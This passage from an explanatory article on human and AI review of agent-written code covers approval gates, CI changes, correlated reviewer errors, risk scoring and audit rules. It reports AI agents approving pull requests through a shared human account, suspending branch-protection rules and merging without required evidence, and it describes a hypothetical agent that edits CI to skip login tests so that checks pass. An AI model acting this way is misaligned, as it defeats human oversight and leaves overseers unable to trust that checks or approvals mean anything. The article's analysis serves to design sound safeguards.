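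GitHub also has no conditional approvals. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes instead, because that can block it.

Enforcement also had gaps, since agents sometimes merged changes without the required evidence while the rule was off or on branches it didn't cover.

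Manji mainly recommends giving each agent its own identity. MewDesign has the same problem with a shared account, but separate accounts alone won't solve it. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent with its own account could still approve another account's pull request. The rule that counts approvals has to ignore agents. A team can do this with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the codebase. If the file lists only people and GitHub requires an owner's approval, agents can still comment, but their approvals don't count.

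The gate's settings need the same protection. Every change to the branch rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent's session, because the account that approved pull requests could also suspend the rule requiring approval. Only people should be able to change those settings, through accounts whose credentials no agent holds. Human decisions should also be logged through a separate channel, because an entry reading "approved by Adam" doesn't prove that Adam approved anything if an agent could have written it.

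Manji studied his own team at one small company and managed both engineers he surveyed. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, and the agents were still using his account three days after it ended. Even so, the study establishes that a perfect approval record doesn't show that a person looked at anything.

### When a change alters its own checks

Some pull requests change both the application and the files that control how it is built, tested and deployed. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) searched 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 for these combined changes, which made up about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests. They paired each one with a similar change to application code alone, and counted how many merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author.

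| Author and dataset | Pairs | Uninspected, application code only | Uninspected, deployment files too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Uninspected agent changes to deployment files merged in a median of about half an hour. Inspected ones took a median of 49.8 hours in the first dataset and 15.6 hours in the second. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, and reviewers may also have chosen to inspect the harder changes, so the gap doesn't measure how long a review takes.

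The two datasets differ on whether deployment files get extra attention. The more consistent finding is that agents' changes got less outside attention than people's. The definition of inspection could explain part of this gap, because a change would count as uninspected if someone carefully read their own agent's work and merged it without comment. But the gap also appeared among contributors with no formal role in the project. In that group, outsiders reviewed 82.7% of people's changes and 63.6% of agents'.

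A change to the checks needs separate review because passing those checks doesn't show that the change is safe. Suppose an agent adds the lockout, and the login tests now take twenty minutes because they wait for locked accounts to reopen. To save time, the agent edits the CI configuration to skip them. CI then runs the remaining tests and reports a pass, which is accurate but doesn't cover logins. An attacker can also edit the configuration deliberately, to make the company's build machines run commands of the attacker's choice. Security researchers call this poisoned pipeline execution.

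Many edits to the checks are legitimate. For example, a new database may need a new test setup. A team can split the work into two pull requests. The first changes only the checks, and a person approves it after seeing that the changed checks still catch known faults in the old code. The second changes the application and can't touch the checks. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring a person's approval whenever a change touches listed folders, such as the one that holds the CI configuration, and switching off automatic merging for those changes.

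This rule would add little work for reviewers, because fewer than 10% of the agents' pull requests in either dataset touched deployment files. Applying it to every test file would add much more, since agents add tests all the time. A reasonable compromise is to let agents add tests without approval but require a person's approval to edit or delete existing ones.

### Can agents replace human code review?

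*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can already take over code review for most changes. Teams use review to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes, and Monperrus says agents can do all four faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, yet a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. Someone facing hundreds of plausible lines from an agent will tend to approve them because the tests pass. Monperrus therefore considers compulsory human review of agent-written code a dead end, because it provides little assurance and creates a growing queue.

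He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when it is unsure. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

The paper contains no new data. Its criticism of human review is the stronger half, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects, 61% received no review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. Even these figures overstate how much people read, because the researchers counted short remarks such as "thanks" as reviews, and about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

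The claim that agents review well enough to take over from people is the weaker half of the argument. A common objection is that projects merge a smaller share of the changes that only agents have reviewed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of 281 such pull requests, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The paper concludes that agents should assist human reviewers, not replace them.

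But the merge rate is a poor measure of review quality. A reviewer who approved everything would score 100%, higher than one who stopped every faulty change. The comparison also covers only pull requests whose reviewers left comments without a formal verdict, and the agents in it couldn't approve anything. If no person commented on a change, the project may not have wanted it. GitHub's security scanner had reviewed 36 of the 98 abandoned changes, more than any other tool, and it normally comments only when it finds a possible flaw. So the lower rate could mean that the agents reviewed badly, that they caught real problems, or that nobody cared about the changes.

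Shen and colleagues tested reviewing directly, using 90 agent-written patches for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. The models could run code and write their own tests, but could not see the official fix.

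| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches. By the researchers' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark is wrong. If a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong ones and 91% of the correct ones, about 9% of the accepted patches would still be wrong. That would nearly halve the share of faulty changes, at an average of nine cents a review with Opus. The reviewer would be a useful filter, but far too weak to be the only check before changes reach a payment service.

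These patches were difficult to judge because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may also require something the original request didn't, so accepting them could have been reasonable. The experiment is evidence against relying on agents alone, but it doesn't show that people would have done better, because no human reviewers judged the same patches.

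Companies are moving towards Monperrus's position while keeping his exceptions. GitHub announced that administrators can let its reviewing agent approve pull requests, an option that is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of the product.

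Spreading knowledge is the hardest goal of review for agents to take over. Monperrus suggests that agents write explanations when a change merges, though he accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026), the engineer Addy Osmani describes merging an agent's feature for marking favourites after its tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A few days later he wanted to adjust it, found that he couldn't explain how it worked, and had to go through the code step by step. A written explanation would have helped only if he had read it. The delay was harmless for a favourites button, but a login outage will last longer if the engineer fixing it first has to learn how the login system works.

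### Reviewers who miss the same defects

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss the same defect 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10%, and the second review adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

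where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5.5%. Out of 1,000 defects, 10 would get through with independent reviewers, 55 with half-correlated ones and 100 with identical ones.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an agent reviewing code from its own model family is close to the worst case, because their shared training tends to produce the same errors. It also points out that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself. If a request says to lock accounts after 5 wrong passwords, but an agent misreads it and writes 50 in both the code and the test, the two will agree. A reviewer can notice the mistake only by seeing the 5 somewhere else.

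Two reviews by the same model can still be useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a solver had proved insecure and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. They recognised 70 as insecure. Asking a model to find flaws apparently helps it see ones it has just written. But every sample was insecure, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 89 out of 89.

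In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

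Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated. This is a problem for Monperrus's main answer to missed defects, which is to require several agents to agree. If the pattern also holds for code review, better models would each miss fewer defects, but a second reviewer would catch fewer of the defects the first one missed than its own miss rate suggests.

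Manji points out that an engineer who checks an agent's findings may also miss what the agent missed. Both Bashi engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed code, such as real financial data or boundary values. One engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although it had passed in CI. To check the lockout, someone could open the test release, enter five wrong passwords and then try the right one. This takes a minute and would expose the limit of 50 even if every agent had misread the request in the same way.

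### Where to spend people's attention

Bhati argues that reading every line limits agents' output to the speed of human review, and that the depth of review should depend on risk. A team then needs a way to recognise risky changes before anyone reads them.

Amazon's Prime Video freezes all software releases during live sport, when millions of people are watching, although only about 5% of its changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to identify risky changes from the code alone, using 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. On changes left out of its training, the model flagged 78.8% of the risky ones, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky.

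Out of 1,000 changes, 50 of them risky, a person would therefore have to read about 43, of which around 39 would be risky. The other 11 risky changes would get through among the 957 that the model didn't flag. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked directly which changes were risky, caught about as many but would have flagged nearly 250.

The complexity of the code predicted risk much better than the size of the change. The F1 score combines the two rates, and a perfect score is 1. A model using only features of the code's structure, such as the number of branches and how deeply conditions are nested, scored 0.809. A model using only the amount of change, such as lines added and files touched, scored 0.565. Removing the size figures from the full model made no real difference. A rule that sends every change of more than 200 lines to a person, like the one in Calboreanu's system, is easy to apply, but that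 person probably spends much of their time on long, simple edits.

Prime Video hasn't yet used the model during a live event, and 149 incidents is a small sample. The test also mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was judging, which wouldn't be possible in real use.

Meta already accepts some low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and a reviewing agent. Each kind of automated change needs a good record over the previous 60 days, including few reverts and few rejections by people. The system excludes any kind of change whose name contains a word such as "test", so that nobody automates changes to the test machinery by accident.

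A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, not how bad the incident would be. Raising the lockout limit from 5 to 50 failed logins adds no branches or nesting to the code, so a model like Prime Video's would probably not flag it. A few kinds of change should therefore always go to a person, whatever their score. For most companies, these would include changes to who can log in, how money moves, what deletes data, what agents may access and how the checks work.

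For the remaining changes, people can often judge a plan faster than the code. A one-page plan for the lockout would show that the agent intends to reuse the "disabled" mark from closed accounts, which is hard to spot in thirty lines of code. Anthropic's figures suggest that people are more careful with plans than with routine prompts. But the code may not follow the plan, so the reviewer also needs evidence about the result.

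*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests written by AI. Most said they initially trust these less than pull requests written by people, and they seem to look for credible evidence and a clearly responsible person. These answers are self-reported, so reviewers' actual habits may differ. For the lockout, useful evidence would include the results of the old login tests, a recording of six login attempts in the test release and a count of the accounts the database change affects. The agent can collect all of this, but it shouldn't be able to edit the tests or the recording.

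Osmani adds that people can step in before the work is finished. They can shape a task at the start, redirect it while it is under way, or take it over when an agent gets stuck. Stepping in usually takes the least effort between phases, for example after planning and before coding, when there is a definite result to judge and nothing yet depends on it. In his own small software factory, a simple search feature took 7 minutes, while the favourites feature took 56, with two rejections by the automatic checks and one human decision. Another task correctly stopped to ask him a question, but he couldn't work out where to type the answer. An agent that stops for a person should also tell them what it needs and how to reply.

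This kind of guidance also takes attention. Osmani sometimes has five or ten agent sessions open, and once asked for a dark colour scheme in the wrong project. He recommends that agents stop producing work when human review falls behind. If agents finish 40 changes a day that need human review and the team can review 30, the queue grows by 50 in a five-day week. Unless the team slows the agents down or sends fewer changes to people, the reviewers will start to skim. Bashi AI merged about 129 changes a week in its last few weeks in the study. Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would have taken 43 hours a week, more than a full-time job for one of its three engineers.

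### What auditors ask for, and who answers

None of the standards that Manji consulted requires a person to read every line. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Under the relevant criterion, CC8.1, the company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't require a second person to review them.

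Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence for that criterion. Once a company describes a control to an auditor, it has to follow that description, even if the standard would have accepted something else. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. An auditor would naturally read those approvals as Manji's own decisions. He plans to disclose how the approvals were made, but no auditor has yet ruled on whether that is enough.

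SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering on its way to users, has a stricter rule in its current draft. The rule would require two trusted persons to agree to any change to a protected branch, so a team that adopted it couldn't count an agent's approval as one of the two.

Neither SOC 2 nor SLSA is a law. Monperrus makes an exception for regulated code that needs a named, legally responsible person, but he doesn't list the laws that require one. These requirements vary by industry and country, so a company that makes medical or banking software has to check which ones apply to it before it removes a human approval.

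An engineer who approves 200 changes a day can't know much about any of them, so naming that engineer as the person responsible mainly settles whom to blame afterwards. For the lockout, the company could record which manager chose five attempts and accepted the downside for customers, which engineer judged the evidence from the test release, and who is on call with the authority to switch the feature off. Each of them would have a decision small enough to understand and the power to change it.
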